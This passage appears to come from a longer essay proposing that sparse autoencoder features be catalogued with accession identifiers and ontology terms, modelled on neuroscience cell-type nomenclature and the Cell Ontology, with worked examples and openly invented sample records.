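1. The analyst supplies the tree of clusters, a table with the cluster of each cell, and default values for the remaining fields. Here the defaults include the taxonomy identifier CCN201908210, the assignee Trygve Bakken and a link to the original study.
2. A script gives an accession identifier to every cluster and every branch of the tree. Clusters keep their original names as preferred aliases, and branches start without one.
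3. The analyst edits the resulting table by hand, adding aliases and any further cell sets. CS201908210_154, for example, contains all the nuclei that came from neurosurgery.
4. The script produces a table of zeros and ones that shows which cells belong to each set.

One of the other clusters, "Inh L1-4 LAMP5 LCP2", corresponds to the neurons that Boldog and colleagues had named rosehip cells. The analyst therefore adds "Rosehip" as an additional alias. Readers who know only that name can then find the cluster, which keeps its original name. If the match turned out to be wrong, the analyst could delete "Rosehip", and every paper that cited the accession identifier would still refer to the same cells.

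The table from step 4 defines the accession identifier exactly by listing the cells in the set, which the name pattern can't do. *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* (Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues, 2019) called for a standard nomenclature based on gene expression, but it described the clusters as probabilistic, not defined by a few necessary and sufficient markers. A name with two marker genes is therefore a short description of the cluster, and some of its cells may not fit that description.

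### A name that several units should share

The aligned alias is a shared label by design. Miller and colleagues' best example is "Sst Chodl", the name of a rare type of neuron. It corresponds to the only known inhibitory neurons of the cortex that send long-range connections. Researchers studied the primary motor cortex in several species, measuring RNA and two chemical properties of DNA (methylation and open chromatin). Eight of the resulting cell sets contain these neurons, and five of them show how the names vary:

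| Accession identifier | Species and measurement | Preferred alias | Aligned alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS201912131_40 | Human, RNA | Inh L1-6 SST NPY | Sst Chodl |
| CS202002273_8 | Human, open chromatin | Inh L1-6 SST NPY | Sst Chodl |
| CS202002272_12 | Human, methylation | Inh L1-5 SST AHR | (blank) |
| CS201912132_1 | Marmoset, RNA | Inh SST NPY | Sst Chodl |
| CS202002013_28 | Mouse, RNA | Sst Chodl | Sst Chodl |

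The eight sets have four different preferred aliases, so a reader could easily miss that they match. Seven of them share the same aligned alias, which does no harm because each set also has its own accession identifier. Someone auditing a feature catalogue with both kinds of name should count repeats only among the preferred names in that catalogue.

The human methylation set's aligned alias is blank because the set includes several types of neuron besides Sst Chodl, so the alias would be misleading. An additional alias lists the seven RNA clusters that the set corresponds to. Similarly, if a feature matches only a mixture of features in another SAE, an annotator could list those features and leave the aligned name blank. Miller and colleagues also left most turtle excitatory neurons without an aligned alias. These neurons express combinations of genes that are expressed in separate cell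 types in mammals, and nobody could establish which mammalian types they correspond to.

In the preprint version of their paper, Miller and colleagues also list the seven people who assigned names for the eight sets and the two studies they cited. A reader who doubts a name can see whom to ask and which data to check.

### How later atlases name their clusters

The whole-mouse-brain atlas of 2023 has 5,322 clusters, but its builders wrote descriptive names only for the 338 subclasses. According to *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, a subclass name combines the brain region or regions, the main neurotransmitter (the chemical the neurons signal with) and sometimes one or two marker genes. A supertype's name is its subclass's name plus a number, and a cluster's name is its own number followed by its supertype's name. In an invented example, the subclass "MB GABA"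 contains the supertype "MB GABA_3", which contains the cluster "4321 MB GABA_3".

Every cluster name is unique, but on average 16 clusters share the same words and differ only in their numbers. A separate table lists each cluster's marker genes and locations. Describing the subclass in the name makes sense because more specific names would have relied on less certain divisions. When the researchers held back some of the cells and reassigned them, the median accuracy was 0.98 for subclasses and 0.87 for clusters.

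The cluster numbers follow the order of the tree, so adding a cluster in the middle would change every number after it. This makes the numbers poor permanent references. Before publication, the atlas went from 5,283 clusters to 5,200 after the researchers removed noise, then to 5,322 after they divided some clusters further and added cells from another method. The atlas also has accession identifiers based on the CCN, the Allen Institute's proposal. Under the CCN, a revised atlas would receive a new taxonomy identifier and a new set of accession identifiers, while the old ones would continue to refer to the old clusters.

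Other projects have built on the CCN. *Brain Data Standards* (Tan, Kir and colleagues, 2023) used its files for the mouse, human and marmoset motor cortex as input to an ontology. Each of 890 clusters and groups kept its full CCN record and was linked to the gene expression data. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026) covers more than 17.4 million cells from humans, macaques and marmosets. It presents its taxonomy as a versioned reference with standardised names and compares this with the standards of genome science. But these two projects are weak evidence that the rules have spread more widely, because both belong to the US BRAIN Initiative and involved the Allen Institute, as did the mouse atlas.

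For the fruit fly's visual system, *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* instead keeps historical names where they exist and prefers short ones because they are easier to remember. Most consist of a base, such as "Tm" or "Dm", and a number. The paper concedes that no perfect nomenclature is possible for such a varied set of neurons. Outsiders learn little from these short names, which suit a community that already knows what "Tm" means.

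Local names can also hide the fact that two groups are working with the same thing. *The Neuron Phenotype Ontology* describes two sets of neurons that came from the same genetically modified line of mice. One laboratory called the line "SST" and the other "Sst-IRES-FlpO". Even if each name were unique within its own collection, a search for one would miss the neurons listed under the other. The ontology's curators had to check the sources to find out what each name meant, then linked both to one identifier.

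### Names that imply false properties

The CCN's pattern for aligned aliases uses properties that should stay the same across species and brain regions. An excitatory neuron's name gives its layer and where it sends its connections, as in "L2/3 IT 4". An inhibitory neuron's name is based on a canonical marker gene, as in "Pvalb 3". But cells don't always have the properties in their names.

"L4 IT" originally meant a neuron in layer 4 of the cortex that projects within the telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the cortex. Tan and colleagues, who describe the Cell Ontology, point out that recent studies use the name in regions that have no layer 4. Miller and colleagues explain how this can happen. When researchers compared the motor cortex with the middle temporal gyrus, they found neurons in the motor cortex that resembled layer 4 neurons, although the motor cortex has no apparent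 distinct layer 4. The name reflects a real similarity, but it could mislead a reader into thinking these cells are in layer 4.

"VIP" neurons, named after a peptide they produce, have a similar problem. Tan and colleagues cite cell types with "VIP" in their names that express the peptide's gene no more strongly than many inhibitory neurons without "VIP" in theirs. In both cases, researchers had matched cells by their overall gene expression and copied the name of the closest match. The name was correct for the original cells, but the match didn't establish that the new cells had the same properties.

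A name can also be accurate without identifying a single type. Two distinct populations of inhibitory neurons express the gene *LAMP5*, and one of them is called "Lamp5 Lhx6". If "Lamp5 neuron" meant any inhibitory neuron that expresses *LAMP5*, it would cover both.

One remedy, tried in an extension of the Cell Ontology, is to add "-like" to a name when the cell type lacks a property the name implies, as in "L4 IT-like". The suffix warns readers but doesn't specify whether the layer or the projection is missing. Tan and colleagues object that the resulting terms differ from the ones biologists use. They propose keeping the familiar name and listing the properties separately. An editor would then record VIP expression only for types that express VIP above background, and explain the exceptions in a comment.

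Separate properties are better for a catalogue because a curator can check and correct them individually. But they help only readers who open the record. In a figure, readers see only the name, so adding "-like" to it may be worth the awkwardness.

Feature labels could go wrong in the same way. An annotator might copy the label "plural nouns, promotes 'are'" to a feature in a new SAE without checking that feature's effects. One possible solution is to put the old label in an aligned-name field and leave the field for the feature's effects blank until somebody has measured them.

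### The identifiers that features already have

Every SAE feature already has an exact address, made up of the model, the layer, the dictionary and the feature's index. On Neuronpedia, the address is the model's name, the SAE's name (which usually includes the layer) and a number. The address is enough to tell apart all 101 "plural nouns" features in McCann's corpus if it also includes the component of the layer.

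A feature's address is easier to apply to new data than a cell set's accession identifier. The accession identifier refers to a list of cells that researchers have already measured, so deciding whether a new cell belongs to the set requires a separate matching method. A feature's address refers to a set of weights, and anyone who has those weights can run a new text through the SAE to see whether the feature fires.

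A feature's index is arbitrary, because an SAE adds up its features and the order doesn't matter. If a researcher swapped features 17 and 4321, along with their encoder weights and offsets, the SAE would work exactly as before. Nothing in training therefore ties a plural-noun feature to a particular index. After retraining from a different random seed, index 4321 will usually belong to an unrelated feature.

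Retraining does little harm if the new SAE has a new name. But if a team trains the old SAE further and publishes it under the same name, existing addresses will still work while referring to features that have changed. The CCN avoids this by requiring a new taxonomy identifier for every clustering. A feature catalogue could likewise require a new identifier for every new set of weights. It could also publish a checksum, a short code computed from the weights file that changes if the file does.

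The catalogue's maintainers should also publish a table that maps the old features to the new ones. Tan and colleagues consider a cell atlas unsuitable as a reference if it changes rapidly and radically without clean mappings between versions. SAEs make that standard hard to meet. In a table for two of Paulo and Belrose's 131,000-feature SAEs, about 92,000 of the old features would be marked "no match". The old accession identifiers for those features can only lead back to the old weights, so the maintainers have to keep those weights available.

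### A sample record for one feature

The following record adapts the CCN to feature A from the earlier examples. It is an illustration, and all the values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Catalogue identifier | FC202603020 |
| Accession identifier | F202603020_4321 |
| Address | Model M, layer 3 attention output, SAE with 16,384 features, index 4321 |
| Checksum of the weights | 7c1e90ab |
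| Preferred name | Plural nouns, mostly in algebra |
| Additional names | Plural nouns (original label) |
| Aligned name | Algebra plurals (also the aligned name of F202509150_977; correlation of activations 0.91) |
| Activates on | Plural nouns; 80% of activating texts are algebra and 10% other science |
| Promotes | Not yet measured |
| Detection score | 0.95 |
| Lowest discrimination score | 0.80, against F202603020_9006, "plural nouns in scientific writing, rarely in code" |
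| Features with the same preferred name | None; five others at this site had the same original label |
| Group | F202603020_G12, "plural nouns", six features |
| Source of the original label | Explainer model X, from 40 excerpts, 2 March 2026 |
| Source of the preferred name | Annotator Y, after comparing the feature with its neighbours, 9 March 2026 |

The group has its own identifier, as a branch of the tree does in the CCN. A researcher who wants to suppress every plural-noun feature at this site can cite the group, and one who wants only the algebra feature can cite F202603020_4321. The original label is still useful as the group's name, even though it never identified one specific feature.

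The record needs to give the source of each name separately because labels depend on how they were produced. If an explainer later proves unreliable, a curator can then find every label it wrote.

Software can fill in most of the entries, namely the identifiers, address, checksum, scores and group size. The names and the comparison with neighbours take more effort, so a catalogue could start with the automatic entries and let people add the rest for the features they use.

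### Whether an accession identifier only relocates the problem

One possible objection is that a reader can't tell what a feature does from the code F202603020_4321. They have to look up its description, and if that is "plural nouns", the original problem remains. McCann argues that collisions arise because there are fewer short descriptions than features. Three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form a trillion different strings, so the shortage is of short descriptions that are both accurate and easy to understand. Accession identifiers don't make such descriptions easier to find.

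The objection is right about search. If someone wants the feature for plural nouns in algebra and finds 101 entries labelled "plural nouns", giving each entry a different code doesn't help them find the right one.

This argument is less convincing for someone who already has a particular feature and wants others to find it. Take the feature that GPT-5 labelled as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", which actually fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. Suppose a researcher published an experiment on this feature and cited only the label. Once a curator had corrected the label, readers would no longer find the feature under the published description. They might choose another feature that does fire on those verbs, and fail to reproduce the experiment. If the researcher had cited the accession identifier, readers could still find the right feature after the correction.

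The Cell Ontology already works this way. Its editors replaced the outdated label "pneumocyte" with "pulmonary alveolar epithelial cell". A contributor can request such a change by quoting the term's identifier and giving the new name. The identifier stays the same, so existing data don't need new annotations.

Accession identifiers also remove an incentive to make labels more specific than the evidence supports. If every label has to be unique, an annotator may add a qualification just to distinguish one feature from another. If each feature has its own identifier, a label can remain "plural nouns" until somebody has tested the qualification. The catalogue should still show how many other features have the same label, because otherwise the unique identifiers could make an unfinished description look complete.

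## Tying labels to an ontology

An accession identifier picks out one feature, but it doesn't help someone find every feature related to plural nouns. A text search for "plural nouns" would miss a feature labelled "words for several things, such as 'enzymes'". Biologists have the same problem when one laboratory writes "AT2" and another writes "type II pneumocyte" for the same lung cell. To deal with it, they use an ontology, a controlled vocabulary whose terms have identifiers, definitions and stated relations to one another.

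### What a term adds to a word

The main ontology for cells is the Cell Ontology, first released in 2004. Tan and colleagues use its term for the alveolar type 2 cell to show what a term contains:

| Part of the term | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CL:0002063 | Datasets can cite the term even if its name changes |
| Name and synonyms | Pulmonary alveolar type 2 cell; type II pneumocyte | A search for either name finds the same data |
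| Parent classes | Alveolar epithelial cell; cuboidal epithelial cell | A search for either parent also finds this type |
| Distinguishing properties | Secretes and recycles surfactant, using organelles called lamellar bodies | Separates the cell from others in the same class |
| Links to other ontologies | Surfactant homeostasis; alveolar lamellar body | Connects the cell to genes with known functions |

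The definition gives a parent class, then the properties that distinguish the cell from others in that class. Type 1 cells are also alveolar epithelial cells, but they are flat, whereas type 2 cells are roughly cube-shaped. The label "plural nouns, mostly in algebra" has the same structure, but a text label doesn't mark which part is the parent class in a form software can read.

The links in the last row lead to the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary of what genes do. It connects lamellar bodies with genes including *ABCA3*, which Duong and colleagues used as a marker for type 2 cells. This connection may explain why the marker works. Tan and colleagues looked for such connections throughout the Cell Ontology and found 600 markers, across 136 cell types, that reflect their cell type's defining structure or function.

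Stated relations also let a program called a reasoner check the ontology for contradictions. An earlier version of the ontology placed all taste receptor cells in the tongue, but insects have taste receptor cells and no tongue. Editors now record which animals have each cell type, when they know, so the reasoner can flag such errors before they enter the ontology. The reasoner can also carry a correction through to related terms. Tan and colleagues report that when editors stopped classifying endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, as epithelial cells, the reasoner reclassified more than 40 cell types. In a catalogue of free-text labels, someone would have to find and change each one.

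### Why a term classifies a cluster and does not identify it

The December 2025 release of the Cell Ontology has 3,228 terms and 3,205 synonyms. Much of its influence comes from CELLxGENE, a public database of single-cell data that requires a Cell Ontology term for every cell type. *CZ CELLxGENE Discover* (Abdulla, Aevermann and colleagues, 2024) describes how contributors supply their own cell type labels and fill in 11 required fields, which the platform checks when they submit the data. The rules specify one release of each ontology, so that an identifier has the same name throughout the database. In October 2024 the platform had more than 1,550 datasets and 93.6 million unique cells.

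Tying labels to an ontology makes searching much easier. For example, a page on human T cells combines data labelled with more than 60 terms for kinds of T cell, including data whose contributors never used the general term "T cell".

Tying labels to an ontology also means that many clusters correctly share the same term. Tan and colleagues searched CELLxGENE for alveolar type 2 cells and found the term in 15 datasets. A reader who knows only the term would need another 3.9 bits to identify one of those datasets, and more to identify a cluster if the dataset has several clusters of type 2 cells.

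A term therefore classifies a cluster but does not identify it. This makes terms useful for finding similar clusters elsewhere, which a term that applied to only one cluster could not do. But detail is lost when a term replaces the annotator's own description. A rule in Cellular Semantics' *Slot*, part of a standard for recording cell annotations, requires the closest term available. If an annotator has written "relay interneuron" and the ontology has no such term, the correct entry is "interneuron", which is true of the cluster but also of every other interneuron.

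The standard avoids losing information by keeping the annotator's label in a separate field. The Human Cell Atlas's *Cell Annotation Metadata* similarly has one field for the full name, another for the ontology term, and a yes-or-no field for whether a term exists. Annotators also have to give their reasons and list marker genes. An optional field lets them point out gaps in the ontology, and the example entry proposes four subtypes of amacrine cell, a neuron in the retina.

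Under the guidance in celltype.info's *cell annotation metadata terms*, annotators type out the full name of a cell type they recognise if it has no ontology term, and enter "unknown" if they can't tell what the cells are. Leaving the field empty in both cases would hide the difference. A feature catalogue also needs to distinguish features that lack a term from features that nobody understands, because only the latter need more investigation.

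### Defining a type by its gene expression

Most Cell Ontology terms define a cell type by its appearance, location or function. Many clusters in brain atlases have no such description because researchers know them only from RNA. In 2018, Aevermann and colleagues proposed defining these types with a minimal set of marker genes, a parent class and a description of the specimen. They defined the rosehip neuron as an inhibitory interneuron from layer 1 of the human middle temporal gyrus that selectively expresses *KIT*, *NTNG1* and *POU6F2*.

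Tying labels to an ontology is meant to make cell types from different studies comparable. One study of human blood had named two types of dendritic cell "cDC1" and "cDC2", while another had found six types and named them "DC1" to "DC6". Nobody could tell from the names whether "DC1" was the same as "cDC1", and finding out would have required a new analysis of both datasets.

Markers from a single experiment are a weak basis for a permanent term, however. Tan and colleagues describe the conditions that the Cell Ontology's editors now apply:

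- Wherever possible, there is evidence beyond RNA, such as the cell's location, shape or function.
- The type comes from an atlas that combines several sources, or several independent atlases support it.
- The research community agrees on a reference dataset, usually through a body such as the Human Cell Atlas, and publishes it in versions that others can cite.
- The definition links to that dataset and includes a marker set chosen by NS-Forest, with its F-beta score, precision, recall, species and tissue.

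Some marker sets identify their cell type much better than others. Without the score, a reader might assume that any cell with the listed markers belongs to the type. The editors treat each match between a cluster and a cell type as a hypothesis and publish the evidence for it.

A definition of this kind may fit exactly one cluster in its reference dataset, so within that dataset the term could identify the cluster. Once someone matches a cluster from a second dataset to the term, two clusters share it.

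The Lamp5 Lhx6 neuron shows why the editors link to data and don't rely on a marker alone. If the ontology defined a "Lamp5 neuron" by its expression of *LAMP5*, a reasoner would classify Lamp5 Lhx6 neurons as a subtype. But when researchers group the cells by their overall gene expression, Lamp5 Lhx6 neurons form a separate cluster. The editors therefore give this grouping priority over the single gene.

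They could instead exclude cells that express *LHX6*, but they would need a similar exception wherever two types share a marker. Feature labels can have the same problem. If "plural-noun feature" meant any feature that fires on plural nouns, the label would also cover a feature that fires on every noun.

Another difficulty with hierarchies based on gene expression is that a subtype may lack a property of its parent. A marker that reliably identifies a broad type may not be expressed in a rare subtype, but in an ordinary ontology a reasoner would infer that the subtype inherits it. Tan and colleagues suggest recording such properties as notes that subtypes do not inherit. In a feature catalogue, "promotes plural verbs" should probably be such a note, since it might hold for most of a group of plural-noun features but not for a member that fires mainly on the objects of prepositions.

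### Labelling types that are missing from the training data

Label transfer fails when the reference lacks the right cell type. According to Tan and colleagues, Azimuth and CellTypist may then label a new cell type as a related one. *Leveraging the Cell Ontology to classify unseen cell types* (Wang, Pisco and colleagues, 2021) uses the ontology's structure to address this problem. At the time, the Cell Ontology had 2,331 cell types, and even the largest annotated datasets covered fewer than 5% of them.

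Their program, OnClass, assumes that cell types close together in the ontology also have similar gene expression. Wang and colleagues tested the assumption on annotated cells and found a correlation of 0.65 in the lung and 0.93 in the pancreas. OnClass then works as follows:

1. It matches the cell type names in the training data to ontology terms with similar meanings.
2. It gives every term a position in a shared space, so that terms with close links in the ontology are near one another. This includes terms for which there are no training cells.
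3. It learns to place each training cell near its own term, based on the cell's gene expression.
4. It places a new cell in the same space and scores the terms around it. It then spreads the scores along the ontology's links, so a term with high-scoring neighbours gains some of their score.

Suppose the training data contain T cells and B cells but no natural killer cells. A natural killer cell has much in common with a T cell, so OnClass might place it near the T cells but not among them. If the ontology's links have put the term "natural killer cell" in that region, OnClass can choose it even though no training cell had that label.

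In one test on mouse cells, OnClass correctly labelled 97% of cells from eight types that were missing from the training data. That share fell to 89% with 12 missing types and 54% with about 20. OnClass did best on missing types that had many known types around them.

On a different mouse dataset with 70% of the types missing, OnClass had an AUROC of 0.87, while methods that had to choose a known type stayed below 0.67. But a good ranking can still lead to many wrong labels. With only 30% of the types missing from that dataset, the correct type was among OnClass's top three choices for 56% of the cells. This was at least 50% better than the alternatives but not good enough to use without checking. OnClass also cannot label a type that is missing from the ontology itself.

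A version of OnClass for features would need features with related terms to resemble each other inside the model. They may not, since *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* found that features with similar directions could concern different subjects. Before building it, a researcher could measure whether distance in the vocabulary predicts similarity in decoder direction or activation, using several hundred features with carefully checked terms. If the correlation were weak, spreading scores through the vocabulary would mostly introduce mistakes.

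### Ontology terms on the features of cell models

Researchers have already attached ontology terms to SAE features in neural networks trained on cells. Geneformer and scGPT, each trained on about 30 million cells, resemble language models but use genes as tokens, so their features fire on genes rather than words. Biologists have already catalogued the functions of thousands of genes, so researchers can label the features with terms from those catalogues.

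In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained an SAE on every layer of both models. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and tested whether any term in five biological databases covered more of them than expected by chance. If a term covers 1% of all genes, 20 random genes would include an average of 0.2 genes with that term, so a feature with six such genes among its top 20 would almost certainly get the term. Because this required many tests, Kendiukhov set the threshold so that about 5% of the accepted matches should be false.

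| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Features that ever fire | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features with at least one term | 43,241 (52.4%) | 7,595 (31.0%) |

Geneformer's features had 336,067 matches to terms, or about eight for each feature that had any. Two features from the first layer probably match several of the same terms. Kendiukhov describes one as "cell cycle" and the other as "mitosis", which is one stage of the cell cycle. The first has *CDK1* and *CDC20* among its top genes, and the second has *CDK1* and *MKI67*.

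*Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) measured how often terms repeat. Schuster trained an SAE on multiDGD, a model of human bone marrow cells. For each feature, an automated pipeline compared the 1% of cells that activated it most with cells that did not activate it at all, found the genes that differed, and looked for matching Gene Ontology terms. The pipeline found terms for 4,374 features, 82% of the active features.

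The pipeline used 2,499 different terms. Features with terms had 95.5 each on average, so the average term applied to about 167 features. Some terms applied to only one feature and others to more than 2,500. The most common were broad terms such as "immune response". Identifying one of the 4,374 features takes 12.1 bits of information, and knowing that it has a term shared by 2,500 features only reduces this to 11.3 bits.

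A combination of 95 common terms could still be unique to one feature, but that would prove little, because false matches also make combinations unique. Schuster kept terms with a p-value below 0.01. Without further correction, testing 2,499 terms at that level would produce about 25 false matches per feature, and a random set of 25 terms would almost certainly be unique to one feature. One possible check, proposed here, is to divide the cells in half and annotate every feature separately in each half. If a feature's two sets of terms resemble each other more than they resemble any other feature's, the combination contains information about that feature.

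The share of features with terms also depends on the method. Schuster's pipeline annotated 75% of the active features in an SAE trained on Geneformer, compared with Kendiukhov's 52%. The two studies used different versions of Geneformer, ways of choosing genes and thresholds, so neither figure measures how much biology Geneformer has learned.

Kendiukhov also tested whether the terms reflect what the features do. If they do, silencing a feature should mainly affect predictions about the genes its terms cover. For 50 Geneformer features with many terms, the effect on those genes was typically 2.4 times the effect on other genes. In scGPT there was no difference, though Kendiukhov had to use placeholder values for gene expression, which probably weakened the test. The Geneformer result is good evidence that the terms describe these features, but it doesn't show that the terms distinguish one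 cell-cycle feature from another, since silencing either could affect the same genes.

### A vocabulary for language-model features

Language has controlled vocabularies, though it has no equivalent of a gene list. WordNet, a database of English, groups words with the same meaning and links each group to broader ones, so "enzyme" leads to "protein". Universal Dependencies, a standard for marking up grammar, has a tag for plural number. The proposal below applies such vocabularies to features, based on the practice in biology.

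An annotator could test for terms much as Kendiukhov did, using the words on which a feature fires in place of genes. For the invented feature A, which fires on plural nouns in algebra, WordNet would probably pick up the mathematics. It would miss the plural, because it lists nouns in the singular. Universal Dependencies would pick up the plural and miss the mathematics. The catalogue would therefore need terms from both, just as the Cell Ontology takes functions from the Gene Ontology and locations from an anatomy ontology. Feature A's entry might contain these invented values:

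| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Preferred name | Plural nouns, mostly in algebra |
| Grammar term | Plural number |
| Subject term | Algebra |
| Does one term cover the whole name? | No |
| Evidence | 95% of firing tokens are plural, against 8% of all tokens; 80% of activating texts are algebra |
| Other features with both terms | 3 |

A search for "plural number" would find feature A and every other plural feature, whatever words their labels use. A search for "algebra" would find feature A along with features for equations and variables. Software could also flag contradictions, such as when a feature has the terms for both singular and plural number but its label mentions only one.

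Standard terms would also make shared labels easier to count. One term could cover all 41 features in McCann's corpus whose labels concern promoting or predicting plural verbs, and an auditor would no longer have to guess which differences in wording matter. The count would rise because it would be more accurate.

The last row of the table is necessary because three other features have the same two terms. Readers still need the preferred name and the accession identifier to tell the features apart.

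Annotators could add new terms to this vocabulary under conditions like those the Cell Ontology sets for cell types defined by gene expression. They would look for evidence beyond the activating texts, such as an effect on the model's output. They would also check that similar features appear in SAEs trained from several random seeds, and link the definition to a feature in a published SAE whose weights will not change. They could report the label's lowest discrimination score instead of an F-beta score.

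Language models could draft the definitions. The Cell Ontology's editors prompt a model to give a general class first, then the characteristics that distinguish the cell type from others in that class. A similar prompt for an explainer would have to include the feature's class and its neighbours, which standard explainer prompts do not. The editors check every draft themselves, and Tan and colleagues cite research in which people with less expertise were more likely to accept a wrong definition. They have also built a program that compares each statement in a definition with the cited papers. In a pilot on 689 statements, its precision and recall were both above 0.9.

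### Concepts that no vocabulary contains

The strongest objection to tying labels to an ontology is that a neural network may use concepts that people have no term for. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* that matching features to known pathways restricts their interpretation to prior knowledge and could hide something new.

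Claye and colleagues compared term matching with an expert's judgement on SAE features from scGPT and another cell model, scVI. To find the genes behind a feature, they paired cells that activated it with the most similar cells that did not. They replaced one gene's value at a time with its value in the similar cell and measured how much the feature's activation changed. An immunologist then interpreted 20 features from each SAE, and software separately looked for matching biological processes.

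Nearly half of the features got no label from either the immunologist or the software. Some may represent biology that nobody has described yet, but Claye and colleagues note that their expert relied on resources that their software did not include. Others may be noise, as nearly half of the language-model features in Kim and colleagues' study seemed to be. The lack of a matching term is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents a new concept.

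Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer's unannotated features were noise. At least 95% of them tended to fire together with annotated features, which suggests that most are not random. But each layer had only 6 to 12 groups of features that fire together, and those groups covered nearly every feature in the layer, so almost any feature would have passed this test. Kendiukhov accepts that showing features are "not noise" doesn't show that they are "biologically meaningful".

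Sometimes a vocabulary has no suitable term for a familiar concept. Claye and colleagues' expert labelled one feature "Myocytes" (muscle cells). The software could only choose from a list of biological processes, so its closest possible match was a process that happens in muscle. WordNet would pose the same problem for a language model's feature for the position of a character within a line. It contains "line" and "position", but neither describes when the feature fires.

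A fixed list does the most harm when annotators have to choose something from it. If the right term is missing, they may choose a broader term, which is at least true, or a sibling term, which is wrong, and a catalogue user can't tell a forced match from a good one. Annotators should be able to enter "no term", and they should measure how often their method assigns a term by chance. For example, they could run the same test on random sets of words as common as the words that activate each feature. If 30% of the random sets received a term, finding terms for 50% of the features would be much less impressive.

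Unmatched features can also show where the vocabulary needs new terms. The Cell Ontology's editors have added more than 1,000 cell types since 2019, many because annotators reported missing terms. If annotators independently wrote "position in line" for dozens of unmatched features, and similar features appeared in several SAEs, that would be a good reason to add a term.
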